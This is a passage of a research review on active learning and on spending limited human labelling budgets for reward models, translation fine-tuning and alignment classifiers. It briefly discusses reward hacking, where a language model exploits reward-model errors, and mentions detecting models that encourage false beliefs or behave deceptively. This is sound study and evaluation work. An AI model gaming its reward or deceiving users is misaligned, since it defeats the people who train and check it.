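The reward models in this experiment were well calibrated, so poor calibration can't explain the result.

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer the first summary in each of 200 pairs. In 100 of the pairs, the summaries are equally good and people choose at random. In the other 100, everyone would agree on the better summary, but the model hasn't learned what people look for, and the first summary is better in 50 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on all 200 pairs and uncertainty sampling ranks them equally, but only labels from the second 100 would improve its predictions.

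Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write this as an equation. For a calibrated model that makes the prediction $q_X$ on input $X$ with true label $Y$,

$$\mathbb E\big[H(q_X)\big]=H(Y\mid X)+I(Y;X\mid q_X)$$

The left side is the average entropy of the model's predictions. The first term on the right is the noise in the labels, and the second is the information about the label that the input contains but the prediction misses. Calibration guarantees that the two terms add up to the average entropy, but not how large each one is. In the example, the entropy is 0.69 for every comparison, but it is all noise in the first hundred comparisons and all missing information in the second hundred. In an extreme case from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a language model that ignores the text so far and gives every word a probability equal to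 its average frequency is perfectly calibrated.

Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because the noise in people's judgements varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to hide the uncertainty that more labels could remove.

In *To Softmax, or Not to Softmax*, Gonsior, Magino and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the model's probabilities. They fine-tuned language models on seven text classification datasets, increasing the number of labels from 25 to 525, and ran each experiment ten times. For selection, they replaced the ordinary probabilities with eight alternatives, including ensembles, dropout and two calibration methods. They trained a separate model with ordinary probabilities on the chosen examples, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of examples.

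Most of the alternatives were so effective at finding the most uncertain examples that they selected mainly outliers, and labelling only outliers made the results worse. When Gonsior and colleagues skipped the most uncertain few percent of examples, several alternatives did better than ordinary probabilities. Temperature scaling, one of the calibration methods, could not have helped with two classes, because it rescales every prediction by the same rule and so leaves the examples in the same order of uncertainty.

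### Ensembles with a shared start

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble gave poor estimates because its members were too alike. All of them started from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labels changes those weights only slightly. If pretraining didn't cover something, every member has the same gap, and they may all give the same wrong answer. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, so Gleave and Irving expect a trade-off between needing few labels and getting good estimates from an ensemble. They suggest pretraining the ensemble members separately.

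In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in its reward model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But when one reward model picked a response as best, others from the same pretraining run agreed with its high score much more than those from other runs did. Two reward models from different runs picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

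These results support the first part of Gleave and Irving's explanation, that starting every ensemble member from the same pretrained model hides disagreement. But separately pretrained members still shared some errors. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a high reward to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Eisenstein and colleagues released their pretrained models, but nobody appears to have used such an ensemble to choose which examples to label. Doing so would test the rest of the explanation.

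Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how quickly the disagreement disappears. They trained small language models that predict text one character at a time, and split some training runs into several branches partway through. Each branch then saw the remaining data in a different order. If the branches share a fraction $s$ of their training, the disagreement they lose compared with fully independent models is about

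$$0.857\,s^{0.445}$$

Branches that separate halfway through training lose 63% of the disagreement, and those that separate with a tenth of training left lose about 82%. Training only small added weights, known as LoRA adapters, reduces the remaining disagreement by a further factor of two to four. By these figures, full branches that separate after 62.5% of training keep about 30% of the disagreement, and pairs of adapters keep 8% to 15%.

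Errors shared by all ensemble members harm selection because disagreement cannot reveal them. Lower disagreement does not by itself harm selection, since an equal reduction on every example leaves the ranking unchanged. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied uncertainty about the next character or word, and fine-tuning on a new task may add disagreement.

AI judges trained from the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel increased the panel's effective size by only 0.11 judges. Because the errors of different models are also correlated, training the judges from several models instead of one would probably help only in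 part.

### Translation with 100 examples

Even a perfect estimate of a model's errors would not be enough to choose useful examples if those with the largest errors were poor training data. Flores and colleagues tested this in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models to translate from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino, using a pool of 10,000 sentence pairs for each language. They first compared six selection methods with random selection at 100 labels, with three runs each. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences they shared with a reference translation.

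| Model | Higher average than random | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Total | 27 of 54 | 7 of 54 |

Active learning significantly beat random selection in only 7 of 54 configurations, never by more than 2 points. It had the higher average in 27 of the 54, as one would expect if it made no difference. Results at 500 labels were similar.

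With only three runs per method, a result can count as significant here only if every run with selected examples beats every run with random ones. By luck alone, that would happen in one comparison out of 20, or about 2.7 of the 54. Seven passed, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the six methods for each model and language share the same three random runs. All three of Gemma's wins came from Afrikaans. The test would also miss a true lead as large as the typical variation between runs about three-quarters of the time. BALD averaged 0.7 points above random selection on the two larger models, which could be a small real gain, or BALD could just be the luckiest of the six methods.

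### Do the scores predict the result of training?

Flores and colleagues then left out the selection loop and drew 100 random sets of 100 examples. They fine-tuned a model on each set and computed 11 measures of how uncertain the model was about the set and how varied the set was. If the reasoning behind active learning holds, models should translate better when trained on sets that are more varied or that the model is more uncertain about.

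The measures did not predict test scores. Of the 99 correlations between a measure and a test score, only one was statistically significant, and it was 0.29. All 11 measures together explained between 5% and 15% of the variance in test scores, depending on the model and language, with an average of 9% across the nine combinations. Even that overstates their value, because 11 columns of random numbers would explain about 11% of the variance in 100 results by chance. With sets of 500 examples, the measures explained an average of 11%.

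But random sets are a weak test of selection, because their average uncertainty hardly differs from one set to another. If uncertainty follows a bell curve in the pool, the average over 100 random examples varies only a tenth as much as the uncertainty of single examples. The 100 most uncertain examples out of 10,000 would average 2.7 standard deviations above the pool's mean, about 27 times as far from it as a typical random set. A score could therefore be unrelated to results among random sets and still predict results at the extremes. The direct comparison with random selection covers those extremes, and it also showed no reliable gain.

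### Examples the model can already translate

In another experiment, which covered a wider range of examples, Flores and colleagues sorted the pool by how well the model translated each sentence before fine-tuning, divided it into ten equal groups, and trained on 500 examples from each group. Models generally did best after training on sentences they already translated well or fairly well. Selection methods picked few of these sentences and chose mostly from the lower and middle groups.

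Wrong reference translations could explain part of this, because they can give good translations low scores. Flores and colleagues inspected the Filipino data by hand and didn't find this problem, but they didn't check the other two languages. Hacohen and colleagues' theory offers another explanation, since it predicts that typical examples help more than hard ones when there are few labels.

Projects can't reverse the ranking and label the easy sentences, because the experiment measured difficulty by comparing the model's output with the reference translation, which is the label a project would have to pay for. A project could use the model's confidence instead, but in the experiment with random sets, average confidence did not predict results in either direction.

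### The same examples in a different order

The test scores of the 100 random sets varied a lot, and most of the variation had nothing to do with which examples were in them. Flores and colleagues took ten random sets and trained on each one ten times, with the examples in a different order each time. They then calculated how much of the total variance came from differences between runs on the same set:

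$$\text{share from order}=\frac{\text{variance within sets}}{\text{variance within sets}+\text{variance between sets}}$$

The share ranged from 53% to 90% with 100 examples and from 65% to 94% with 500. The random seed that shuffled the examples may also have changed other random parts of training, so their order may not account for all of it.

These shares slightly understate the effect of luck. The average of ten runs still contains some luck, so ten equally good sets would appear to differ, and luck's share would come out at about 91% instead of 100%. After a correction for this, the choice of examples accounts for roughly 1% to 44% of the variance at 100 examples, which is the most that any measure of a set's content could explain.

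The order of training examples can affect a model's errors. In one run, the model saw the Filipino word *panalangin* (prayer) at step 91 and went on to use it wrongly in 253 of 1,012 test translations. In another run, it saw the word at step 14 and never misused it this way. In this part of the study, the model trained on one example at a time, which makes such errors more likely. The main experiments used batches of eight, and larger batches might reduce the effect of order further. Flores and colleagues looked for a pattern in the good orders, such as easy examples before hard ones, and found no strong evidence of one.

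The effect of example order helps explain why comparisons of selection methods so often disagree. A method that adds half a point is hard to detect when reshuffling the same examples changes the score by more than that. Choosing examples can still be worthwhile, because the effect of order averages out over many runs while the benefit of a better set remains. In Jukić and Šnajder's experiments with BERT, steadier training turned erratic differences into small, consistent gains, which suggests that it might do the same in translation.

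Dealing with the order of training examples may also take less effort than choosing which ones to label. A project can train on the same labels in ten different orders and keep the model that does best on held-out examples. This takes more computation but needs no extra labels beyond the held-out set. Flores and colleagues already used 100 held-out examples to decide when to stop training, as many as in their smaller labeling budget.

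### Have better uncertainty estimates restored the gains?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models: an ensemble of small networks on frozen features, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout in a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian linear layer. None was consistently best, and all four were similarly well calibrated. The model's size and initialization mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that used frozen features improved considerably when the features came from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

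*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also reports inconsistent results for dropout and ensembles across three preference datasets. Its own calibrated intervals better identified which predicted rewards were reliable. Neither paper tests whether its estimates help choose examples whose labels would improve the model, which is a different task from identifying reliable predictions.

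*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote responses, and an ensemble on frozen features predicted each response's reward, with an uncertainty range. A selection rule then picked two responses for an AI judge to compare. These labels trained a chat model, using DPO, and a separate reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences below 0.008 for the chat model and 0.02 for the reward model are within the noise.

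| Pair of responses | Chat model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Small model against large model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a clearly worse chat model than random selection did. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference was within the noise. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked far better. The chat model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

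The last row of the table suggests why. The method in that row always pairs a response from a very small model with one from a much larger model in the same family and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It needs no labels, yet it gave the chat model the largest gain. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments, a chat model seems to benefit from a clear contrast between responses even when the better one is obvious. The reward model did much worse with these pairs than with random ones.

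Large gaps did not help in the 2026 online DPO study, where the model being trained generated all the responses. These responses probably differ much less in quality than responses from 30 different models.

The strongest evidence for better uncertainty estimates comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added 100 small networks to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Each small network is paired with another whose random weights stay fixed, and its prediction includes the fixed network's output. Training can cancel out the fixed network's influence where there are labels, but elsewhere the random outputs remain and keep the 100 predictions different. This gives the ensemble some of the variety that a shared pretrained start removes, without the need to pretrain several models.

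For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most gets labeled. Both the reward model and the language model train after every batch of 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the language model matched one trained on 200,000 labels with the standard offline method, which labels only responses from the original model. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, far beyond the range they tested.

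The tenfold saving may come partly from frequent updates, which the offline method also lacks. The online method is a fairer baseline because it updates as often but labels two randomly chosen responses out of 16. Selection beat this baseline too, so the uncertainty estimates probably contributed, although the version with selection also had a larger reward network. A simulator built on a larger language model both provided the labels and judged the final responses.

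This method uses almost the same score as Gleave and Irving's variance selection but got the opposite result. The two studies used different ensembles, but they also differed in their candidates and labeling budgets. Asghari and colleagues chose from 120 possible pairs per prompt, all written by the current model, while Gleave and Irving chose from 16 existing comparisons at a time and had a much smaller budget. Gleave and Irving warned that a fixed pool might understate the benefit of active learning. Running the new method with an ordinary ensemble, and everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gain comes from better uncertainty estimates.

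## Spending a limited budget of human labels on alignment

A team training or checking a model's behaviour can often pay for only a few thousand human judgements, and active learning is only one way to use them. Suppose the budget is 3,000 judgements. The split below leaves nearly half uncommitted until the team knows whether active learning beats random selection on its own data.

| Purpose | Judgements | How the team picks the items |
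|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 500 | At random from the whole pool |
| Measuring annotator noise | 200 | A second label on 200 of the evaluation items |
| First training set | 300 | One item from each of 300 clusters |
| Pilot | 600 | 300 at random and 300 by the selection method |
| Main training set | 1,400 | By whichever method the pilot supports |

The order matters more than the exact numbers. The random evaluation sample has to come first, because examples chosen for their difficulty can't replace it later.

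### A random sample for evaluation

Labels from active learning are misleading about how often a model fails. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of the examples wrong in the fifth of a pool it is least certain about, and 2.5% wrong in the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. If uncertainty sampling takes 80% of its labels from the uncertain fifth, the error rate among the labelled examples is 32.5%. An estimate from 500 random labels would usually be within 2.6 percentage points of the true 10%.

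The $1/p$ weights that Beygelzimer and colleagues used in training can correct this. Examples in the uncertain fifth were four times as likely to get a label as under random selection, so each should count a quarter. The others were a quarter as likely, so each should count four times, which brings the estimate back to 10%. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived exact weights for a method that draws examples one at a time:

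$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of labels, and $q_m$ is the probability with which the method picked its $m$-th example. If $N$ is much larger than $M$, the weight is close to $1/(Nq_m)$.

These weights remove the bias only if every remaining example has some chance of selection. A method that always takes the top-ranked example gives the others no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time, but that can make the estimate unstable. If 10% of picks are random, an example that only a random pick could select gets a weight of about 10. Among 500 labels, one error on such an example adds about two percentage points to the estimated error rate.

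*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in estimating the accuracy of language models that write out their answers. The researchers used a smaller model's uncertainty to choose which test questions to label. With weights of this kind, neither of the two uncertainty scores they tried beat random selection on any of four benchmarks. Some questions that were easy for the small model were hard for the large one, and their heavy weights dominated the estimate.

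Their own method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the small model's repeated answers differ in meaning. It draws questions at random within each group, taking more from the groups where results should vary most, and weights each group's average by the group's size. This needed 22.9% fewer labels than random selection for the same precision. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, also report savings for classification when a smaller model is used to choose test examples. On an evaluation set of 500, a saving of 22.9% is about 115 labels, so a small team could reasonably keep to random selection.

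Random samples are sometimes unrepresentative too. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on part of a benchmark with their scores on all of it. Most random subsets gave scores close to the full-benchmark scores, but a few were far off. Models tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores, and testing more models doesn't average out the error. On 44 text benchmarks, scores on a random tenth of the items differed from the full-benchmark scores by 3.2 points on average.

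Ling and colleagues reduced this to 2.7 points by drawing many random subsets and keeping the most representative one. They ran a few cheap models on a larger sample and picked the subset on which those models' scores came closest to their averages on the larger sample. A team that already has an AI judge's scores for its pool could run a similar check before paying for labels.

Reweighting matters less for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that it improved linear regression but could harm neural networks. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that large networks fit their training examples so closely that their training error underestimates their error on new data. Training on difficult examples pushes the training error up, so the two biases partly cancel, and correcting only one can make the result worse.

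### Measuring annotator noise

If two annotators answer the same yes-or-no question and each errs independently at rate $\eta$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2=1-2\eta(1-\eta)$$

Agreement of 73% gives a label noise rate $\eta$ of about 0.16. The next table also shows the resulting limit on the label saving under Mussmann and Liang's formula. The saving is less than $1/(2\,\text{Err})$, where Err is the classifier's error. Measured against noisy labels, that error can't fall below $\eta$, so the saving must be less than $1/(2\eta)$.

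| Agreement | Error rate of each annotator | Label saving must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 19 |
| 90% | 5% | 9.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 4.4 |
| 73% | 16% | 3.1 |
| 60% | 28% | 1.8 |

These are upper limits, and real savings are usually much smaller. The error rate is also uncertain. With 200 items labelled twice, an observed agreement of 73% is consistent with true agreement between about 67% and 79%, which implies an error rate between about 12% and 21%.

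The formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to mislabel every item. Agreement of 73% could also mean that they guess on 54% of the items and never err on the rest, which would make the average error rate 27%, not 16%. Reading the items they disagreed on will often show which case is closer to the truth. If the disagreements cluster around one kind of request, clearer instructions may help more than any selection method. Annotators can also share a misunderstanding and agree on the wrong label, which makes the noise look lower than it is.

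Noise also limits what the evaluation can show. Against labels with 16% errors, a perfect classifier would score only 84%.

### Duplicates, clusters and a pilot

Removing near-duplicates takes little effort and carries little risk. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) filtered the adverts, removed duplicates, clustered the rest and had a language model review one advert from each cluster. They then applied that decision to the rest of the cluster. This cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and found twice as many violations as an older model. The same steps would work with human reviewers.

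When clustering chat transcripts, a team should compute features from the prompt and response together, because "Yes, that dose is fine" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in adverts that become offensive only when they appear next to a particular search query.

Labelling one item per cluster gives the first model varied training examples, which helped greatly in Gupte and colleagues' experiments on images. In the pilot, the team then adds 300 random labels to one copy of this set and 300 selected labels to another. The team trains on each copy with at least five random seeds, because in the translation experiments random variation between training runs often mattered more than the choice of examples. The random labels join the final training set whichever method does better.

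A pilot this small can detect only large gains. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of the 500 evaluation items, a lead of less than about three points could easily be due to chance. Most of active learning's leads over random selection on balanced text tasks were smaller than that. Its leads on rare classes were often larger, so the pilot is most useful when the classes of interest are rare.

If selection doesn't clearly beat random sampling, the team should label random examples from the deduplicated pool. Even if selection does better, the team should include a good share of random examples when the labels will later train a different model, since examples chosen for one model can work poorly for its successor. A team that suspects its model relies on a misleading cue has a reason to try uncertainty sampling even when the classes are balanced, as Tamkin and colleagues found with photographs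 of birds.

### Finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts

Suppose a chat model encourages users' false beliefs in 1% of its transcripts, and a team wants to train a classifier to detect this. Labelling 2,000 random transcripts would find about 20 cases. If the team first screens the transcripts with an AI judge or a keyword search, and 20% of the flagged transcripts are real cases, labelling 2,000 of those would find about 400.

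The screen can be fairly crude. If a pool of 80,000 transcripts contains 800 cases, a screen could miss half of them and wrongly flag 2% of the other transcripts, and 20% of the flagged transcripts would still be real cases. But the pool has to be large, because at the same rate a pool of 10,000 transcripts contains only 100 cases.

A search for likely cases picks the transcripts to which the classifier gives the highest probability, whereas uncertainty sampling picks those with a probability near 50%. At first the two may choose the same transcripts, because a classifier that has seen few cases rarely gives any transcript more than 50%, so the highest probabilities are also the closest to 50%. Once the classifier gives typical cases a high probability, the search keeps choosing them, while uncertainty sampling moves on to borderline ones.

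In *FunnelAL*, Rostami and Goodwin (2026) measured the difference by searching 2.15 million wildlife photographs for 20 species, each in roughly one photograph in 10,000. Each search started from one photograph of the species and one of something else. The FunnelAL method first retrieves photographs whose frozen features resemble those of known examples. A small model trained on the labels so far then picks those most likely to show the species. When fewer of these picks turn out to be correct, the method fills part of each batch with photographs on which several classifiers disagree.

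They also tested the method from *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026), which chooses photographs to label from those its classifier predicts to be positive, starting with the least certain. The table shows results after 600 labels. The last column is the F1 score of a classifier trained on those labels.

| Method | Share of the species' photographs found | Classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5% | 0.200 |
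| Uncertainty sampling | 51% | 0.726 |
| FunnelAL | 82% | 0.581 |
| Positive-First Most Ambiguous | 84% | 0.715 |

FunnelAL found far more of the photographs than uncertainty sampling did, but its labels trained a worse classifier, probably because fewer of them were for lookalikes, which help a classifier learn what to exclude. Positive-First Most Ambiguous ended up finding slightly more photographs than FunnelAL, but more slowly, and its classifier was nearly as good as the one from uncertainty sampling. This method looks like the best starting point for a team that wants both a collection of cases and a detector.

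The F1 scores depend partly on how Rostami and Goodwin trained the final classifier. They added a random sample of unlabelled photographs to the training set and treated them all as negatives. On a small set of aerial photographs, FunnelAL's lead in F1 over uncertainty sampling disappeared when the classifier was trained only on the labelled photographs.

The number of cases found can also be misleading, because a classifier learns less from 400 near-identical transcripts than from 100 varied ones. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* therefore evaluates a search mainly by how much of the class's variety it covers.

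Species may be easier to find than behaviours, because photographs of one species tend to have similar features. Transcripts in which a model misleads someone may have little in common except the deception. A team with a few known cases can check whether those cases are close together in the feature space before relying on a similarity search.

Rare behaviours also make evaluation harder. The 500 random evaluation transcripts would contain only about five cases, too few to measure how many the classifier misses. The team could instead draw 250 at random from the flagged transcripts and 250 from the rest, and weight the results by each group's total size. The flagged sample would contain about 50 cases, enough for a usable estimate of the screen's precision. The unflagged sample would contain only one or two, so the number of missed cases would remain very uncertain.

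### When the extra computation pays for itself

Selection is worth its cost if the labels it saves are worth more than the computation and engineering it requires. Let $n$ be the number of selected labels, $c$ the price of a random label, and $s$ the label saving. Selected examples may take longer to label, so let $t$ be their labelling time relative to random ones. With $K$ for the extra cost of computation and engineering, selection pays if

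$$n\,c\,(s-t)>K$$

In the online DPO experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, selection added 172 seconds to each cycle. Whether selection saves money overall depends heavily on the price of a label. The table gives the label saving that selection would need to break even, assuming 64 labels per cycle, $3 per hour for each graphics processor (GPU), equal labelling times and no engineering cost.

| Source of labels | Assumed price per label | Saving needed, one GPU | Saving needed, eight GPUs |
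|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.001 | 3.2 | 19 |
| Crowd worker | $0.50 | 1.004 | 1.04 |
| Expert | $10 | 1.0002 | 1.002 |

The overhead of active selection is a good reason to choose examples at random when a cheap AI judge supplies the labels. That overhead is trivial compared with the cost of paid experts, provided that selection reduces the number of labels needed. But random selection usually had the higher win rate in those experiments, and a method that needs more labels is not justified even when labels are expensive.

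Paying an expert to wait for each batch can cost more than the computation that selects it. At $60 an hour, a 172-second wait costs $2.87, compared with $0.14 for one GPU. The team can avoid this wait by choosing the next batch while the expert labels the current one, but the model that chooses it will then be one batch out of date.

Engineering is often the largest cost. Suppose 2,000 selected labels are as useful as 3,000 random ones. Selection then saves $10,000 with experts at $10 a label, but only $500 with crowd workers at $0.50. If the selected examples take 30% longer to label, the savings fall to $4,000 and $200. A week of an engineer's time could cost more than $500, so a team that needs only a few thousand cheap labels should probably not build a selection system from scratch.

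### More annotators or better ones

The same money could pay for three annotators to label each item instead of one. If each annotator errs independently 16% of the time, their majority vote errs about 7% of the time, but each item costs three times as much to label.

For training, labeling new items is usually a better use of the budget than labeling the same items again. An error rate of $\eta$ multiplies the signal in a label by $1-2\eta$, and the number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its strength, so one label is worth roughly $(1-2\eta)^2$ of a perfect one. At 16% errors that is 0.46, so three labels on three different items are worth about 1.4 perfect labels, while three labels on the same item, combined by majority vote, are worth about 0.74.

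*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from real annotations. It uses the votes of a few annotators to predict how their whole panel will label an item. On three sets of dialogues, a second extra vote on the same item improved the prediction only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over many items did better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings, and statistically significantly so in 14. Extra votes still make sense for evaluation items, where one wrong label can distort every later comparison.

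Better-qualified annotators are a different investment, because they can correct errors that the others share. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google did this for classifiers of unsafe adverts:

1. A language model labels a large set of adverts, for example as clickbait or harmless.
2. The system clusters the two groups separately and finds places where their clusters overlap.
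3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of similar adverts to which the model gave different labels, and sends them to experts.
4. The system splits the expert labels at random into two sets. One trains the model further, and the other evaluates it.
5. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two small Gemini models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on two tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

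| Agreement (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25B model with experts, trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model with experts, trained on selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8B model with experts, trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model with experts, trained on selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

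The baseline used about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, while the selected sets had 250 to 450 expert-labelled training examples, about 200 to 400 times fewer. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which the post gives no detailed results.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from selection, because it didn't include a comparison with a few hundred randomly chosen examples labelled by experts. The new training sets differed from the old ones in who labelled them, how the system chose the examples, and the share of unsafe adverts, which rose from about 5% to about 40%. In production fewer than 1% of adverts are clickbait, so 400 random ones would contain at most about four, compared with about 160 in a set that is 40% positive. Finding the rare class and using experts probably both mattered a great deal. Krause and Chang report that the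 method reliably beat crowdsourced labels only when the experts' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was above 0.8.

The evaluation also used adverts chosen because they were easy to confuse, so the kappas measure agreement on borderline cases. Agreement on ordinary adverts could be quite different.

Expert labels could still be cheaper. On the easier task, two expert ratings for each of about 650 items make about 1,300 judgements, including those for evaluation. These cost less than 100,000 crowd labels if an expert judgement costs less than about 77 times as much as a crowd label.

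Whether a smaller project should pay for experts depends on the type of error it needs to remove. If crowd workers err at random 20% of the time and experts 5% of the time, an expert label is worth about 2.25 crowd labels by the formula above, which rarely justifies the price. But if the crowd workers have misunderstood the policy, more of their labels will only repeat the mistake. Asking an expert to relabel 100 of the crowd-labeled items would show which problem the team has.

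### People for contested items, AI for the rest

AI judges can label the easy items so that people label only the contested ones. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model label every preference pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. It ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports their existing labels. Pairs at the top keep their labels. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly favours the other response, the labels are probably wrong, so the method reverses them. People label pairs from the uncertain region just above the bottom, and the method then retrains the reward model on the corrected data.

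Xu and colleagues report matching the results of full human labelling with only 6–7% of the human labels, both on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and on summaries of Reddit posts. This is a much larger reduction than active learning usually achieves, because an AI labels most of the pairs that active learning would leave unlabelled.

The method depends on the AI's mistakes looking unusual. If the AI judge always prefers confident answers, the reward model will learn that preference and strongly support the mistaken labels. Those pairs will be near the top of the ranking, where hardly anyone checks them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample from the top, but it contains fewer than 0.1% of the pairs and can reveal only a serious mismatch. A team could reserve a tenth of its human labels for random pairs on which the AI seems sure.

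*ACT as Human* (2025) uses a model to flag likely mistakes in AI labels and sends those items to human annotators. The paper recommends measuring the AI's error rate first, setting the human budget to that share of the items, and adding a buffer because the search for mistakes is imperfect. A 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining gap in accuracy on four of six datasets. If the AI is wrong on 15% of items, 2,000 human labels would cover about 13,000 items without the buffer.

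Another method, HyPER, from *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), predicts how well a reward model would perform with each possible split between human and AI labels, and picks the best split. The paper's experiments did not test whether the gains carry over to DPO. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reuses each human label by showing the labelled pair to AI judges whenever they compare a similar pair of responses. This should make typical pairs more useful for people to label than unusual ones, because more of the remaining pairs will resemble them.

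AI labels are riskier when the aim is to measure behaviour. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 language models on 37 annotation tasks and checked whether their labels led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. On several tasks, more than half were wrong even though the labels had F1 scores above 0.93. A team that uses an AI judge to test whether a new model is more deceptive than the last one could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if nearly all of the judge's labels are correct.

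A random sample of human labels can correct an estimate made by an AI judge. Suppose the judge flags 22% of 50,000 transcripts. People label a random 500 of them, and the judge's flag rate on those 500 is two percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 20%. If the judge and the people disagree on 6% of transcripts, this estimate is about as precise as one from 1,300 human labels alone. The correction also works if some transcripts are more likely than others to get a human label, as long as the team knows each transcript's probability of being labeled and none is zero.

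### What random selection misses

Random selection can easily miss rare but severe failures. If 500 random transcripts contain no case of a model helping with a violent crime, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Using the whole budget to label 3,000 random transcripts and finding no cases would lower this limit only to 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million conversations. For failures this serious, a team needs to search for them deliberately, including with prompts written to provoke them.

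A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the behaviour is absent, because the screen may miss it. The team can test the screen by adding known or invented cases to the pool and counting how many it flags. The test is most useful if the added cases differ in style from the ones used to design the screen.

Minority views can also be lost, even when items are chosen at random. Suppose 10% of people consider a response insulting and everyone else finds it acceptable. With three random annotators, the majority vote will be "insulting" only about 3% of the time. Majority voting, the usual way of cleaning labels, therefore removes most of the minority's judgements, and a model trained on the result will learn that the response is acceptable.

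Capturing minority views takes more annotators on the items where views differ. *Who and What?* (2026) points out that a panel that reflects the whole population needs many annotators per item, which teams with little money may not be able to afford. It suggests using existing datasets to find the kinds of content on which particular groups of annotators differ, and spending more of the budget there. Recruiting by group also reduces the number of annotators needed. To get five people from a 10% minority, a team needs about 50 random annotators per item, but only ten if it recruits five from the minority and five from everyone else. With 1,000 judgements, it can then cover 100 items instead of 20.

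*Who Should We Listen to More?* chooses which comparisons people should label and has AI judges label the rest. It measures success by how well the labels represent the preferences of each simulated type of user, not by average accuracy. Under that measure, disagreement between annotators is part of the information the team is paying for, and a selection method that avoids it as noise would lose that information.
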